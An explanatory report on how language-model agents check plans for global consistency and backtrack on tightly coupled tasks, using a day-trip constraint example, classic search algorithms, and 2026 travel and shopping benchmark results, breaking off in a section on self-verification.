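# Backtracking and global consistency checking by language-model agents on tightly coupled planning tasks

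## What are global consistency checking and backtracking?

Global consistency checking means testing whether all the decisions made so far in a plan together satisfy all the conditions. Backtracking means withdrawing an earlier decision that led to a conflict and trying another in its place. People do both when they draw up a school timetable by hand. Computer scientists have studied them for decades as parts of a general theory of search. *Backtracking algorithms for constraint satisfaction problems* (Dechter and Frost, 1999) dates the first description of the basic backtracking procedure to more than a century earlier.

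The two skills now matter in practice for language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text and produce text, because people use these models as agents. An agent is a language model that works in a loop. It requests an action from an outside program, reads the result, and repeats this until it has an answer or has completed a task. Each request is a tool call. An agent planning a day trip might make one tool call to fetch a museum's entry times and another to look up the journey to the station. The loop doesn't ensure that the agent will check all its choices together or return to an early choice when they conflict, so either the model must do this itself or developers must build it into the surrounding software.

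### A day trip as a constraint satisfaction problem

A traveller with one day in a city wants to see a museum and a gallery, have lunch, and be at the station by 16:00. Travel between any two places takes 30 minutes.

| Activity | Length | When it can happen |
|---|---|---|
| Museum | 2 hours | Entry at 10:00 or 13:30 |
| Gallery | 1.5 hours | Open 9:00–13:00 |
| Lunch | 1 hour | Between 12:00 and 14:30 |

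The standard way to state such a task precisely is as a constraint satisfaction problem. It has a set of variables, one for each decision; a domain for each variable, which is the finite set of values it may take; and constraints, each of which permits only certain combinations of values for some of the variables. A solution gives every variable a value from its domain and satisfies every constraint. In *ATLAS*, Choi, Yoon and colleagues (2025) write travel planning by language-model agents in this form. Their variables include the first day's lunch and the first night's hotel, and one constraint is that no restaurant may appear twice in a trip.

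In the day trip, the variables are three starting times. If visits start on the hour or half hour, the museum has two possible values, the gallery has six (9:00 to 11:30, since a later start would run past closing) and lunch has four (12:00 to 13:30). That makes 2 × 6 × 4 = 48 complete plans.

Some of the constraints are local, meaning that one decision alone is enough to check them. Opening hours are local. So, in this case, is the train: a visit must end by 15:30 to leave time for the transfer, and one can test that visit by visit. A global constraint depends on several decisions together. For any two activities *i* and *j*, with starting times *s* and lengths *d* in hours, the traveller needs either

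*s*ᵢ + *d*ᵢ + 0.5 ≤ *s*ⱼ or *s*ⱼ + *d*ⱼ + 0.5 ≤ *s*ᵢ.

The traveller must finish one activity and complete the transfer before the other begins. A museum visit and a gallery visit, both at 10:00, each pass every local test, but together they put the traveller in two places at once. A budget would be a wider global constraint, because the total depends on every purchase.

(Constraint programmers use some of these words differently. For van Beek (2006), in *Backtracking Search Algorithms*, a global constraint is a type of constraint that can range over arbitrary subsets of the variables, and Dechter and Frost call a whole problem "globally consistent" when any consistent partial assignment can be extended, one variable at a time, to a solution. That is a much stronger property than passing a check of one particular plan.)

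Of the 48 complete plans, three are valid. The museum has to be at 13:30, which gets the traveller to the station at exactly 16:00. Lunch must then end by 13:00, so it starts at 12:00. The gallery must end by 11:30, so it starts at 9:00, 9:30 or 10:00. A task like this is tightly coupled, meaning that one decision restricts many others and few combinations work. Recent benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) include DeepPlanning and *WorldTravel* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), where a single booking can leave only one valid itinerary. In a loosely coupled task, a planner can take the best-looking option for each decision in turn and rarely have to revise it. Here, that approach fails at the first decision if the traveller prefers an early museum visit.

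### Plans that break no rule and cannot be finished

Suppose the traveller takes the 10:00 museum slot. The visit ends at 12:00, the transfer takes until 12:30, and lunch is from 12:30 to 13:30. This is a partial plan, with two decisions made and one still open, and it breaks no rule.

But the gallery no longer fits. To see it before the museum, the traveller would have to arrive by 8:00, an hour before it opens, and leave by 9:30. After the museum, the earliest possible arrival is 12:30, half an hour before the gallery closes. Moving lunch doesn't help, because the 10:00 slot had already ruled out the gallery before lunch was planned.

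A partial plan is consistent if it satisfies every constraint whose variables all have values. It is completable if the remaining decisions can be made in a way that produces a solution. Every completable plan is consistent, but some consistent plans, such as the museum at 10:00 with lunch at 12:30, are not completable. The constraint between the museum and the gallery cannot be broken until the gallery has a time, so a check limited to decisions already made cannot detect the problem. A planner that checks after every step can therefore pass every check and still reach a dead end, a partial plan that leads to no solution.

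If a planner could test directly for completability after every decision with little computation, it would never have to backtrack, because it would accept only values that belong to some solution. But Van Beek points out that finding exactly which values belong to a solution is at least as hard as solving the problem. An empty plan, with every decision open, is completable exactly when the task has a solution, so a general test for completability would also determine whether any given task can be solved.

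Checking a finished plan takes far less work than deciding whether a partial plan can be completed. A schedule of ten activities has 45 pairs, and checking each pair once shows whether the schedule is consistent. Ten open decisions with six options each have about 60 million possible completions. A good search procedure rules out most of these without examining them one by one, but the general problem is NP-hard. This means, roughly, that no known method avoids explosive growth in computation on every instance, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. A single valid completion proves that a partial plan can be completed, but proving that it cannot requires ruling out every possible completion, and no short proof is known to exist in general.

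This describes the worst case as tasks grow. A day trip with forty-eight combinations is small enough to write them all out. Some large problems are easy too. Dechter and Frost note that when every constraint joins two variables and the links between variables form a tree (no loops), a quick round of pairwise checks is enough to prevent dead ends in the search. Van Beek also reports that the best backtracking programs routinely solve large, hard instances of practical importance. These programs, called solvers, need someone to state the constraints formally first.

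### Looking ahead

The full test takes too much computation, so search programs use partial ones. The simplest is forward checking. After each decision, the program removes values that conflict with the new choice from the decisions still open. If an open decision has no values left, the program rejects the new choice immediately.

```
forward_check(x = v):
    for each open decision y:
        strike out every option of y that clashes with x = v
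        if y has no options left:
            restore the options and reject x = v
```

Scheduling the museum at 10:00 rules out 12:00 for lunch, leaving three other times, and rules out all six times for the gallery. Forward checking therefore rejects 10:00 before lunch is scheduled. It then tries the museum at 13:30, which leaves only 12:00 for lunch. With lunch at 12:00, the gallery can still take any of its three morning times. The museum's 10:00 slot is the only placement the search has to undo.

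Haralick and Elliott (1979), in *Increasing Tree Search Efficiency for Constraint Satisfaction Problems*, were among the first to describe the method explicitly. They combined it with a second principle, trying first the places most likely to fail, and it beat standard backtracking in every case they tested. It also beat several methods that look further ahead. Van Beek later judged that it beat those methods partly because the test problems were easy, and that programs that look further ahead have since proved more important in practice.

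Forward checking compares each new decision with the open ones but does not compare the open ones with each other, so it can miss conflicts among them. Suppose the traveller on the day trip fixes lunch first, at 12:30. The museum keeps its 10:00 slot and the gallery keeps its four earliest times, so no list is empty and forward checking accepts the choice. But the plan can no longer work, because the only remaining museum slot clashes with every remaining gallery time. A stronger method, maintaining arc consistency, also compares the open decisions with each other. It deletes any value that has no compatible value left under some constraint, and repeats this until nothing changes. It would reject lunch at 12:30 immediately.

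Even arc consistency has limits, though an example with three activities is too small to show them. Van Beek's running example is the puzzle of placing six queens on a six-by-six chessboard so that none attacks another. A queen placed alone in the fifth row of the second column breaks no rule, but no solution has a queen there. Detecting this takes a stronger form of look-ahead than arc consistency, and more computation. Every practical planner therefore balances effort spent looking ahead against effort spent on repair, and because its look-ahead is never complete, it needs a way to backtrack.

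### Going back: the latest choice or the responsible one

Chronological backtracking is the basic form of backtracking. When no value works for the current decision, the solver undoes the most recent choice and tries its next value. If that choice has no values left, the solver undoes the one before it.

Suppose the program plans the day trip without forward checking, choosing times for the museum, then lunch, then the gallery. It sets the museum to 10:00. Lunch at 12:00 fails because of the transfer, but 12:30 works. All six gallery times then fail, so the program undoes its latest choice and moves lunch to 13:00. All six gallery times fail again, and they fail once more after lunch moves to 13:30. After these eighteen failed attempts to place the gallery, the program moves the museum to 13:30, and lunch and the gallery then fit. The last twelve attempts were wasted because the lunch time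 did not cause the conflict. The waste is trivial with three decisions, but if thirty unrelated decisions lie between the mistake and its discovery, a program may work through an enormous number of their combinations before correcting the mistake. Dechter and Frost call this repeated rediscovery of the same conflict thrashing.

The remedy is to record why each option failed. Stallman and Sussman (1976), in *Forward Reasoning and Dependency-Directed Backtracking in a System for Computer-Aided Circuit Analysis*, built a program that analysed electrical circuits by applying rules. With each fact it deduced, the program stored a justification, which consisted of the earlier facts and the rule that produced it. Users could read these justifications to follow the analysis, and the program used them to narrow the search when it ran into a failure. Stallman and Sussman called this dependency-directed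 backtracking and later published the work as a journal article (Stallman and Sussman, 1977). Later writers often call the same general idea backjumping.

In a planner, the record can be quite small. For each failed option, it lists the earlier decisions that ruled that option out. When every option has failed, any decision in the record could be responsible, and the program returns to the most recent of these decisions.

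```
solve(plan):
    if no decision is open: return plan
    x = the next open decision
    blame = {}
    for each option v of x:
        if x = v breaks a constraint with earlier decisions:
            culprits = the earlier decisions in that constraint
        else:
            result = solve(plan + {x = v})
            if result is a finished plan: return result
   *        if x is not in result: return result
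            culprits = result - {x}
        blame = blame + culprits
    return blame
```

The procedure returns either a finished plan or a set of decisions to blame. The starred line makes the program jump back without trying the other values of *x* if changing *x* could not have prevented the failure. Without that line, the procedure is chronological backtracking. In the day trip, all six gallery times clash with the museum, so the blame set contains only the museum, and the program skips lunch and goes straight to the 13:30 slot. It makes six failed gallery attempts before that jump, whereas chronological backtracking would make eighteen.

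This works well only because the program blames the right earlier choice, which it won't always do. A gallery visit at 11:00 or 11:30 clashes with both the 10:00 museum slot and lunch at 12:30. If the program tests the lunch constraint first, it records lunch as the cause for both times, adds lunch to the blame set, and goes back to it. It then tries all three lunch times and saves no work. Van Beek makes the general point that the order in which a program checks constraints affects which explanation it finds, and that the explanation need not be the smallest one. The record in this example is accurate, since lunch at 12:30 does rule out those gallery times, but lunch isn't the reason the day can't work.

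### Keeping track of what depends on what

Jon Doyle's *A truth maintenance system* (1979) made keeping such records the job of a separate component. A truth maintenance system stores each belief with the reasons for it. When two beliefs contradict each other, the system traces their reasons back to the underlying assumptions, withdraws one of those assumptions, and then withdraws every belief that no longer has any support. In the day trip, "the traveller leaves the museum at 12:00" depends on the 10:00 slot, and "lunch cannot start before 12:30" depends on the departure time and the length of the transfer. If the system withdraws the slot, it also withdraws both conclusions, but it keeps the gallery's opening hours because they don't depend on the slot.

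How selectively a search undoes its choices affects how much work it has to repeat. Ginsberg's *Dynamic Backtracking* illustrates this with a map of the United States that must be coloured so that no two neighbouring states match. Someone colours the states along the Mississippi first, then some western states, ending with Arizona, then all of the East, and then finds that no colour works for Nevada. Chronological backtracking would start by recolouring New York. Backjumping correctly returns to Arizona, but it discards the valid colouring of the East because that came later, and may have to find it again many times. Ginsberg's alternative changes Arizona's colour and keeps the later choices, along with any explanation for a rejected colour that does not involve Arizona.

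If the traveller had reserved a window seat on the train after choosing the museum slot but before trying to place the gallery, jumping back to the museum would also discard the seat, even though it had nothing to do with the conflict. Keeping the seat is usually right, but Van Beek cites a result that keeping old explanations can interact badly with how a search program chooses its next decision, and can make the search exponentially slower than starting again from the jump point.

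*DEEPREWIND* (Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues, 2026) revives these ideas for agents that search the web and write research reports, citing Doyle, and Stallman and Sussman, as forerunners. The system keeps a graph of sources, claims, plans and draft passages, with links showing which items depend on which. When new evidence undermines an accepted claim, ordinary program code withdraws it, marks the dependent material as stale or retracted, and leaves independently supported findings alone. A separate step tries to block risky commitments before the agent makes them. With OpenAI's GPT-4o (2024) as the agent's model, the share of accepted commitments that later evidence overturned fell from 31.7% to 13.1%.

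That figure measures the two mechanisms together, and most of the effect presumably comes from the blocking, since rollback acts only once a commitment has failed. The way dependencies are recorded also seems to be an important difference from the systems of the 1970s. Stallman and Sussman's program recorded a justification for a rule it had just applied, so the record was correct by construction. The newer system builds its graph automatically from an agent's text, and Abaskohi and colleagues acknowledge that the graph may lack dependencies. They did not measure how accurate its predicted changes were. If a dependency is missing, the rollback leaves in place something that should have been removed.

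### Three abilities

An agent that gets out of the traveller's difficulty has done three separate things, and it could have failed at any of them.

With the museum at 10:00 and lunch at 12:30, the agent has to notice that the gallery visit cannot fit, ideally before it books anything. An agent without this ability produces an itinerary whose entries may each look reasonable, but which schedules the gallery visit from 14:00 to 15:30, an hour after the gallery has closed.

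The agent then has to find the decision that caused the problem. It can correctly report that the gallery does not fit, but then try to fix the plan by moving lunch, because lunch is the most recent choice and the easiest to change. Moving lunch from 12:30 to 13:00 and then to 13:30 does not make the gallery fit.

Finally, the agent has to revise that decision without breaking the rest of the plan. Suppose it correctly moves the museum to 13:30 and puts the gallery at 9:00, but leaves lunch at 12:30. Lunch now ends at 13:30, so the traveller reaches the museum at 14:00 and misses the entry slot. The agent must also move lunch to 12:00 and change nothing else, so that the traveller keeps the window seat. An agent that discards the whole plan and starts again may well reach a valid one, but it has shown less of this ability, and in a real booking system the extra cancellations could cost money.

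Two agents may produce the same proportion of valid itineraries even though one misses conflicts and the other notices them but repairs the wrong part of the plan. To tell these weaknesses apart, a tester has to examine the intermediate steps or set tasks that isolate one step, such as giving the agent a broken plan and asking only what is wrong with it.

A classical solver starts with the domains and constraints, but an agent has to collect them, and what it has collected may be incomplete. In Choi and colleagues' formulation, the agent fills the domains through tool calls and infers some constraints that no one has stated, such as the expectation that a holiday ends back in the home city. Their checker, itself a language model, can return three verdicts on a plan. It can find the plan valid, find it invalid and send it back for revision, or find that no valid plan exists with the options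 found so far, in which case the agent searches for more.

If the agent's tool call in the day trip had returned only the 10:00 museum slot, the agent would be right to conclude that its options allow no plan. Backtracking over lunch and gallery times would not help, because the 13:30 slot is not among the values it is searching. It would have to go back to the query that produced the list of slots, which came before any decision in the plan.

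## How often do agents produce a plan that works as a whole?

The simplest measure of an agent's planning is whole-plan accuracy, the share of tasks in which the final plan meets every constraint. An itinerary with nineteen valid entries and one visit to a closed gallery counts as a failure.

On TravelPlanner, the 2024 benchmark that started this line of work, OpenAI's GPT-4 produced fully valid plans for 0.6% of requests. Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais (2026) report in *Beyond the Leaderboard* that stronger reasoning models later reached about 10%, and that the best combination of such models with external checking programs reached about 65%. *GroupTravelBench* (2026) reports that solver-based and specially trained planners have largely closed the gap on travel benchmarks of this type. In *HiMAP-Travel* (2026), however, a plain agent passed only 2.1% of the hardest TravelPlanner queries, while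 a team of agents passed 36.8%.

Groups at Alibaba and ByteDance published harder tests in early 2026. Both reported enough detail to examine why plans fail as well as how often.

### Trips and shopping carts

In *DeepPlanning*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave agents two kinds of task. The researchers are on the Alibaba team that also develops the Qwen language models.

In the travel half, an agent plans a two- to seven-day trip between Chinese cities. Each of the 120 requests is given in both Chinese and English. Nine tools let the agent search for trains, flights, hotels, restaurants and attractions, look up coordinates and calculate routes. The tools all read from a fixed offline database with an average of 7,708 records per task, so every agent finds the same seats and prices. The agent is not allowed to ask the user questions. It collects information, then writes the complete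 itinerary, minute by minute, with the price of every item and a total.

One sample plan takes three people from Hefei to Nanjing for two days. On the first morning they leave their hotel by car at 08:30, reach the city wall at 08:42, stay until 10:30 and arrive at a shopping centre at 10:38. The schedule continues like this until they return to the hotel at 18:53, with each activity or ride starting the minute the previous one ends. The total of 2,923 yuan covers train tickets, two hotel rooms, seven car rides, and three people's meals and wall tickets. Replacing one restaurant would change the total and the rides before and after the meal, and perhaps every later start time that day.

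The shopping half has 120 requests in English, each for a cart of several products. The agent has fifteen tools for searching and filtering a catalogue, looking up the user's details and editing the cart. The databases here are small, averaging 171 records, and the task is difficult because of how the products and discounts combine. A coupon may apply only above a certain total, so choosing a more expensive pair of shoes can lower the price of the whole cart, and an agent that picks the cheapest version of each item can miss the lowest total.

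Zhang and colleagues built each task backwards from its solution. They began with a skeleton, such as a departure city, a destination and a date, and added personal requirements, such as a flight after 7:00 or the highest-rated restaurant nearby. Then they added conditions that are not in the request and that an agent can discover only with its tools, such as a sight that closes on the planned day or a flight with too few seats. A program adjusted the database until exactly one best solution remained. A language model then turned the stated conditions into a conversational request, and human experts checked that the wording was clear and the solution reachable.

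Code scores the results. A shopping cart has to match the one correct cart exactly. For travel, a language model converts the written plan into a fixed format, and a program runs 21 checks on it, in eight groups, without comparing it to a reference itinerary. In the last column of this table, "yes" marks the groups that test local constraints in the sense used earlier, and "no" marks those that depend on several entries together.

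| Group | What the program tests | One entry at a time? |
|---|---|---|
| Route consistency | Right number of days, return to the starting city, connected transfers | No |
| Sandbox compliance | Every hotel, sight, meal and train exists in the database | Yes |
| Itinerary structure | Days include meals and sights and end at accommodation | No |
| Time feasibility | No overlaps, enough time for transfers | No |
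| Business hours | Visits and meals fall within opening hours | Yes |
| Duration | Visits and meals last a reasonable time | Yes |
| Cost calculation | The total is correct | No |
| Diversity | Restaurants and attractions vary | No |

A plan earns an eighth of its "commonsense score" for each group of checks it passes in full. Its "personalized score" is 1 if it meets all the user's requests and 0 otherwise. A plan counts as fully correct only if both scores are perfect. The agents' instructions include many of these rules, even details such as meals of one to two hours and a margin after each flight, so few of the failures happen because agents don't know the rules.

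### Scores through 2026

In January 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had the best results when set to high reasoning effort, which makes the model write out long reasoning before it acts or answers. It produced a fully correct travel plan in 35.0% of attempts and the correct shopping cart in 54.2%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 followed with 22.7% and 45.0%. Six of the sixteen reasoning models scored below 1% on travel. Without reasoning, GPT-5.2 fell to 0.4% on travel and Opus 4.5 to 6.7%.

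On Qwen's *DeepPlanning* leaderboard of March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had reached 61.5% on travel and 56.2% on shopping. Since January, the team had revised several shopping tasks and corrected wrong answers in the scoring key. Fourteen of the sixteen model settings that appear in both the January and March tables scored higher on shopping afterwards, while the travel scores did not change. GPT-5.2 rose from 54.2% to 61.4% on shopping, and DeepSeek-V3.2, without reasoning, rose from 10.6% to 38.0%, which seems a large gain for a few corrected answers to explain. Some of the apparent planning failures in the January shopping scores were therefore benchmark errors.

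Later scores come from researchers who used DeepPlanning to test their own methods and ran a plain agent for comparison. Xiao, Moudhgalya and colleagues (*HyperMCTS*, September 2026) used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model. Paul, Quan and colleagues (*HGM-Dual*, October 2026) used GPT-5.4-mini, then raised the plain agent's scores to 64.4% and 66.7% by automatically rewriting its prompts, tools and workflow, though they had also used half of the test tasks for tuning.

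| Model | Scores published | Travel | Shopping | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, high reasoning | March 2026 | 35.0% | 61.4% | Qwen |
| Claude Opus 4.5, reasoning | March 2026 | 22.7% | 51.4% | Qwen |
| Gemini 3 Flash | March 2026 | 5.9% | 61.6% | Qwen |
| Claude Opus 4.6, maximum effort | March 2026 | 61.5% | 56.2% | Qwen |
| Qwen3.6-27B | September 2026 | 10.4% | 46.7% | Xiao and colleagues |
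| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | September 2026 | 13.4% | 41.7% | Xiao and colleagues |
| GPT-5.4-mini, high reasoning | October 2026 | 25.0% | 50.8% | Paul and colleagues |

The last three rows are smaller or cheaper models, so the table doesn't show a trend. LLM Stats' *DeepPlanning* page also lists Alibaba's Qwen3.6-Plus, from April 2026, at 41.5%, presumably the average of the benchmark's two halves. All of these models are weaker than the strongest ones of December 2026, and the best travel score rose by more than 26 points between January and March, so none of these figures is a good guide to what today's strongest agents can do.

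Skill carries over poorly between the benchmark's shopping and travel tasks. Google's Gemini 3 Flash had the best shopping score in March but got only about one in 17 travel plans right. A travel plan contains far more entries than a shopping cart, and each entry has a time and a place as well as a price.

GPT-5.2, the January leader, averaged about 224 tool calls per travel task. Zhang and colleagues found that scores generally rose with the number of calls, and they suggest that agents use the extra calls to confirm times, transfers and budgets. One exception was Opus 4.5, which made slightly fewer calls when it reasoned before acting (72.9 against 79.5) but produced more than three times as many correct travel plans.

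Partial scores on travel also fell as trips grew from two days to seven, and shopping accuracy fell as tasks added price limits and then coupons. Agents may have struggled to keep larger plans consistent, but they may also have made more isolated mistakes, because a seven-day plan contains more opening hours to misread and more prices to copy wrongly.

### What went wrong in 140 failed runs

Zhang and colleagues annotated 140 failed runs of Claude Opus 4.5 with reasoning, 80 from travel and 60 from shopping, and sorted the errors into three groups. In the first, the agent lacks or garbles information. For example, it never looks up the journey between two sights, or it retrieves a price of 100 yuan and writes 150 in the plan. In the second, it has the right information, but a single decision breaks a condition, such as a request for a three-star hotel. In the third, the decisions don't fit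 together. Examples include overlapping activities, days that don't connect, repetitive restaurant choices and coupon combinations that don't give the lowest price.

Global failures, the third group, were the most common, with 101 in travel and 52 in shopping. The travel count is higher than the number of runs, 80, because one run can contain several errors.

The lead in travel is smaller than it looks. In 86 cases, the agent overlooked an implicit local condition, for example by booking four people on a flight with two seats left. That count excludes failures to meet local requirements that users stated outright.

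The shopping count includes both consistency failures and optimisation failures. An agent can detect that a cart is over budget by adding up the prices. But if a cart meets every condition and costs 30 yuan more than the best one, even a perfect consistency checker would accept it. To find the problem, the agent would have to compare the cart with others it did not choose.

Paul and colleagues used a program to classify the errors of their plain GPT-5.4-mini agent. On travel tasks, the two most common categories were time feasibility and itinerary structure, both of which depend on several entries together. On shopping tasks, the most common error was a product that lacked a requested feature. This error occurred in 24.2% of tasks, and an agent could catch it from the product's own page. The earlier study used a different model and different categories, but the comparison suggests that the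 evidence that global errors predominate is stronger for travel than for shopping.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that agents still lack "robust global consistency checking and backtracking" on long, tightly coupled tasks. Their error study classifies the mistakes in failed runs, which does not directly measure either ability. It does not count how often the agent tried to backtrack or how many conflicts it found and fixed in successful runs. Overlapping activities in a final itinerary could mean that the agent never noticed the conflict, noticed it but moved the wrong activity, or never looked up the travel time.

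The researchers could have counted how often agents backtracked in the shopping tasks, because two of the fifteen tools remove a product or a coupon from the cart, and each use leaves a record. Travel is harder to study this way because the agent writes its plan only once, at the end, so any change of mind happens earlier, in its reasoning. The researchers' diagnosis is plausible, but the error counts do not test it.

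### Fixed appointments in five cities

One way to separate some of these alternatives is to give an agent all the information it needs and see whether its plans improve. Researchers at ByteDance ran that test on *WorldTravel*, which has 150 tasks set in Berlin, Vienna, Rome, Barcelona and Florence. They made more than 2,000 web pages that imitate booking sites and travel guides. Then they blocked time slots and reduced the number of available tickets, often until only one valid itinerary remained.

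An itinerary is feasible if it satisfies four kinds of hard constraint. Activity *i* starts at time *s*ᵢ and finishes at time *f*ᵢ, and *j* is the next activity.

| Constraint | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Timed entry | *s*ᵢ ∈ *R*ᵢ | The activity starts at one of the bookable times in *R*ᵢ |
| Opening window | [*s*ᵢ, *f*ᵢ] ⊆ *W*ᵢ | The whole activity falls within the permitted hours *W*ᵢ |
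| Minimum stay | *f*ᵢ − *s*ᵢ ≥ *p*ᵢ | The activity lasts at least *p*ᵢ |
| Gap between activities | *s*ⱼ ≥ *f*ᵢ + τᵢⱼ + δⱼ | The next activity starts only after the journey τᵢⱼ and a margin δⱼ for queues or security |

Only the last formula links two activities. The other three are local, but they restrict the gaps so tightly that choosing one slot can determine most of the day's schedule. The researchers also scored prices and hotel choice, but mistakes in these don't make an itinerary infeasible.

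When the tools returned text, GPT-5.2 produced a feasible itinerary for 32.67% of the tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 came second with 21.33%, and seven of the ten models scored below 15%. When the tools returned screenshots of the web pages, GPT-5.2 dropped to 19.33%. Five people with graduate-level education reached 77.86% on a sample of 30 tasks, a fifth of the total.

The WorldTravel result may understate what GPT-5.2 could do with more tool calls and higher reasoning effort. Agents in that test had at most 30 tool calls per task, and the commercial models ran at their default settings. On DeepPlanning, GPT-5.2 made seven times as many calls, and its travel score rose from 0.4% to 35.0% with high reasoning effort.

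Feasibility fell steeply as the number of hard constraints rose. Averaged over the models, it was 36.3% for tasks with six or seven hard constraints, 18.3% with eight or nine, and 3.4% with ten or eleven. The researchers describe this as a capacity limit at about ten constraints. The limit varies by model. GPT-5.2 stayed above 40% up to nine constraints and fell to 13.5% at ten or eleven, where GLM-4.6 fell to zero.

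For the test with full information, the researchers used 30 tasks with five fixed appointments each, the most in the benchmark. They put every slot, opening window, minimum stay, journey time and margin into the agent's instructions in a structured form. GPT-5.2 scored 36.67% both with and without this information. With it, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro each solved one more task, DeepSeek-V3.2 solved the same number, and ByteDance's own Doubao-1.8-Pro solved three fewer. With so few tasks, differences this small could be chance. But missing information can't be the main reason for GPT-5.2's failures, because it still failed 19 of the 30 tasks when it had all the information.

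The results also leave it unclear whether tighter coupling makes these tasks harder. The researchers measure coupling by the number of fixed appointments, but GPT-5.2 scored no worse on the 30 tasks with the most appointments than on the full set (36.67% against 32.67%). Gemini 3 Pro and Doubao-1.8-Pro also did slightly better on those 30 tasks, while GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2 did slightly worse. One possible reason is that a fixed appointment leaves fewer choices to make. In the day trip described earlier, planning would be easier if the traveller knew that the museum admitted visitors only at 13:30, because that would rule out the 10:00 slot that leads to a dead end. The result seems at odds with the steep fall in scores as the number of constraints rises, unless these 30 tasks happen to have few constraints of other kinds.

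With text from the tools, GPT-5.2's itineraries most often broke the constraints on entry slots and opening hours. It satisfied these in only 51 of the 150 tasks, compared with 75 for length of stay and 113 for gaps and arrival. A feasible itinerary has to satisfy all three types, and GPT-5.2 produced 49 of them, so all but two of the plans with correct entry times were feasible.

An agent that can't make its appointments fit together may schedule a visit outside the available slots to keep the itinerary looking consistent. The error can therefore reflect a problem with the whole plan, even though a planner could catch it by checking each visit separately against a list of slots. In one of the researchers' examples, the agent schedules a morning visit to an exhibition that admits visitors only at 14:00, 16:00 and 17:00. The finished itinerary would look the same whether the agent overlooked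 the times or filled the afternoon first and put the exhibition where there was space.

The scoring program also checks whether a visit starts within a target range written for that task. If the range covers only the slot used in the one valid itinerary, and an agent books a different open slot that leads to a dead end, the program records a timed-entry error. The agent's real mistake was choosing a slot that doesn't fit the rest of the itinerary.

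### Can separate errors explain the low scores?

Zhang and colleagues also take the gap between partial and full scores as a sign that agents struggle to combine correct actions into a coherent plan. In travel planning, for example, GPT-5.2 averaged 85.8% on the partial measures but got only 35.0% of plans fully right. This gap should first be compared with the one that would appear if errors occurred at random in each part of a plan.

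A travel plan has nine parts that can fail, namely the eight groups of checks and the personal requests. If failures in the nine parts were independent of one another, the chance of a fully correct plan would be the product of nine pass rates. The leaderboard has only the average pass rate for the eight groups, which for GPT-5.2 is 88.5%. But eight numbers with a given average have their largest product when they are all equal, so that average is enough to set an upper limit:

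0.885⁸ × 0.833 ≈ 0.31

The last factor is GPT-5.2's pass rate on personal requests. If errors were independent, therefore, at most about 31% of plans would be fully correct, which is close to the 35.0% observed. This calculation is this report's own and uses the published averages. It gives the following results for other models on the leaderboard.

| Model | Average over eight groups | Personal requests | Most that independent errors allow | Observed |
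|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, high reasoning | 88.5% | 83.3% | 31% | 35.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, maximum effort | 86.1% | 80.3% | 24% | 61.5% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus, no reasoning | 83.6% | 79.9% | 19% | 26.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, reasoning | 79.3% | 70.9% | 11% | 22.7% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 78.7% | 65.9% | 10% | 18.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 67.1% | 57.7% | 2% | 5.9% |

Every model in the table scored higher on whole plans than it would have if its errors were independent. With nine separate chances to fail, a model can have high partial scores and still have a low whole-plan score, so the gap between them doesn't by itself show that models find it especially hard to put the parts together.

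In the top two rows, Opus 4.6 had slightly lower partial scores than GPT-5.2 but got far more whole plans right, so its errors must have been concentrated in fewer plans. Based on the same averages, a failed plan by Opus 4.6 failed on about 3.4 of the nine parts, compared with about 1.7 for GPT-5.2.

Such clustering could have several causes. Some tasks may be much harder than others. One wrong decision may cause failures in several groups, as when overlooking a closing day leads to errors in the hours, the schedule and the cost. Some runs may also have ended without a readable itinerary, and these would presumably fail every check. The averages don't distinguish between these causes, so Opus 4.6's high score doesn't prove that it checks its plans as a whole.

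The calculation also doesn't rule out a global weakness. Five of the eight groups test relations between entries, so an agent that is bad at these would have a lower average to begin with. Looking for such a weakness requires comparing the groups. Paul and colleagues did this for GPT-5.4-mini, and their results for travel point to trouble with schedules and structure.

WorldTravel offers better evidence that independent errors don't fully explain the failures. If each constraint had the same independent chance of being met, a feasibility rate of 36.3% with six or seven constraints would imply about 19% with ten or eleven. The models averaged 3.4%. GPT-5.2's results also fall faster than independence would predict. Each constraint may become harder to satisfy as others are added, as one would expect in tightly coupled tasks. But WorldTravel compared different tasks rather than adding constraints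 to the same trip, so the tasks with more constraints may also have harder ones.

GPT-5.2's failed plans typically had only one or two of the nine parts wrong, so an agent that could find those faults might be able to repair many of the plans. Xiao and colleagues show an itinerary that failed because it included the same attraction twice, despite a partial score of 93.8%. A plan gets that score, (7/8 + 1)/2, when it meets every personal request and passes seven of the eight groups. A program could find the repeated visit by comparing the names in the list. The agent would then have to replace it with another place that is open at that hour, close enough to reach and within the budget.

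## Can a language model find the errors in its own plan?

An agent can repair a faulty itinerary only if something finds the fault first. The simplest option is self-verification, in which the language model that wrote the itinerary judges it without an outside check. This needs no extra software and can be used on requests that nobody has translated into formal constraints. In theory, checking a finished plan is also easier than finding one, so a model that plans badly might still check well.

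### The self-critique loop

Most attempts to use self-verification follow the same four steps.

1. Propose: the model writes a complete plan.
2. Judge: in a separate query, the model receives the task and the plan and decides whether the plan is valid.
3. Criticise: if it decides that the plan is invalid, it describes what is wrong.
4. Revise: the model receives the task, the plan and the criticism, and writes a new plan, which goes back to step 2.

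The loop of judging and revising ends when the judge accepts a plan or after a fixed number of rounds. If the model's day trip included a gallery visit after closing time, a good judge would report the error, and a good revision would move the visit to when the gallery is open.

The judge, or verifier, can make two kinds of error. In a false acceptance, it passes an invalid plan, so the loop stops and the traveller gets that plan. In a false rejection, it sends a valid plan back for revision, and the next version may be worse. A verifier is sound if it never makes a false acceptance.

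Even a judge that is usually right can leave the user with mostly bad plans. Suppose that 20 of every 100 proposed plans are valid, and that the judge accepts 90% of the valid plans and 30% of the invalid ones. It accepts 18 valid plans and 24 invalid ones, so only 18 of the 42 accepted plans, or 43%, are valid. In general, if *p* is the share of proposed plans that are valid, *a* the share of valid plans that the judge accepts, and *b* the share of invalid plans that it accepts, then

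share of accepted plans that are valid = *pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*).

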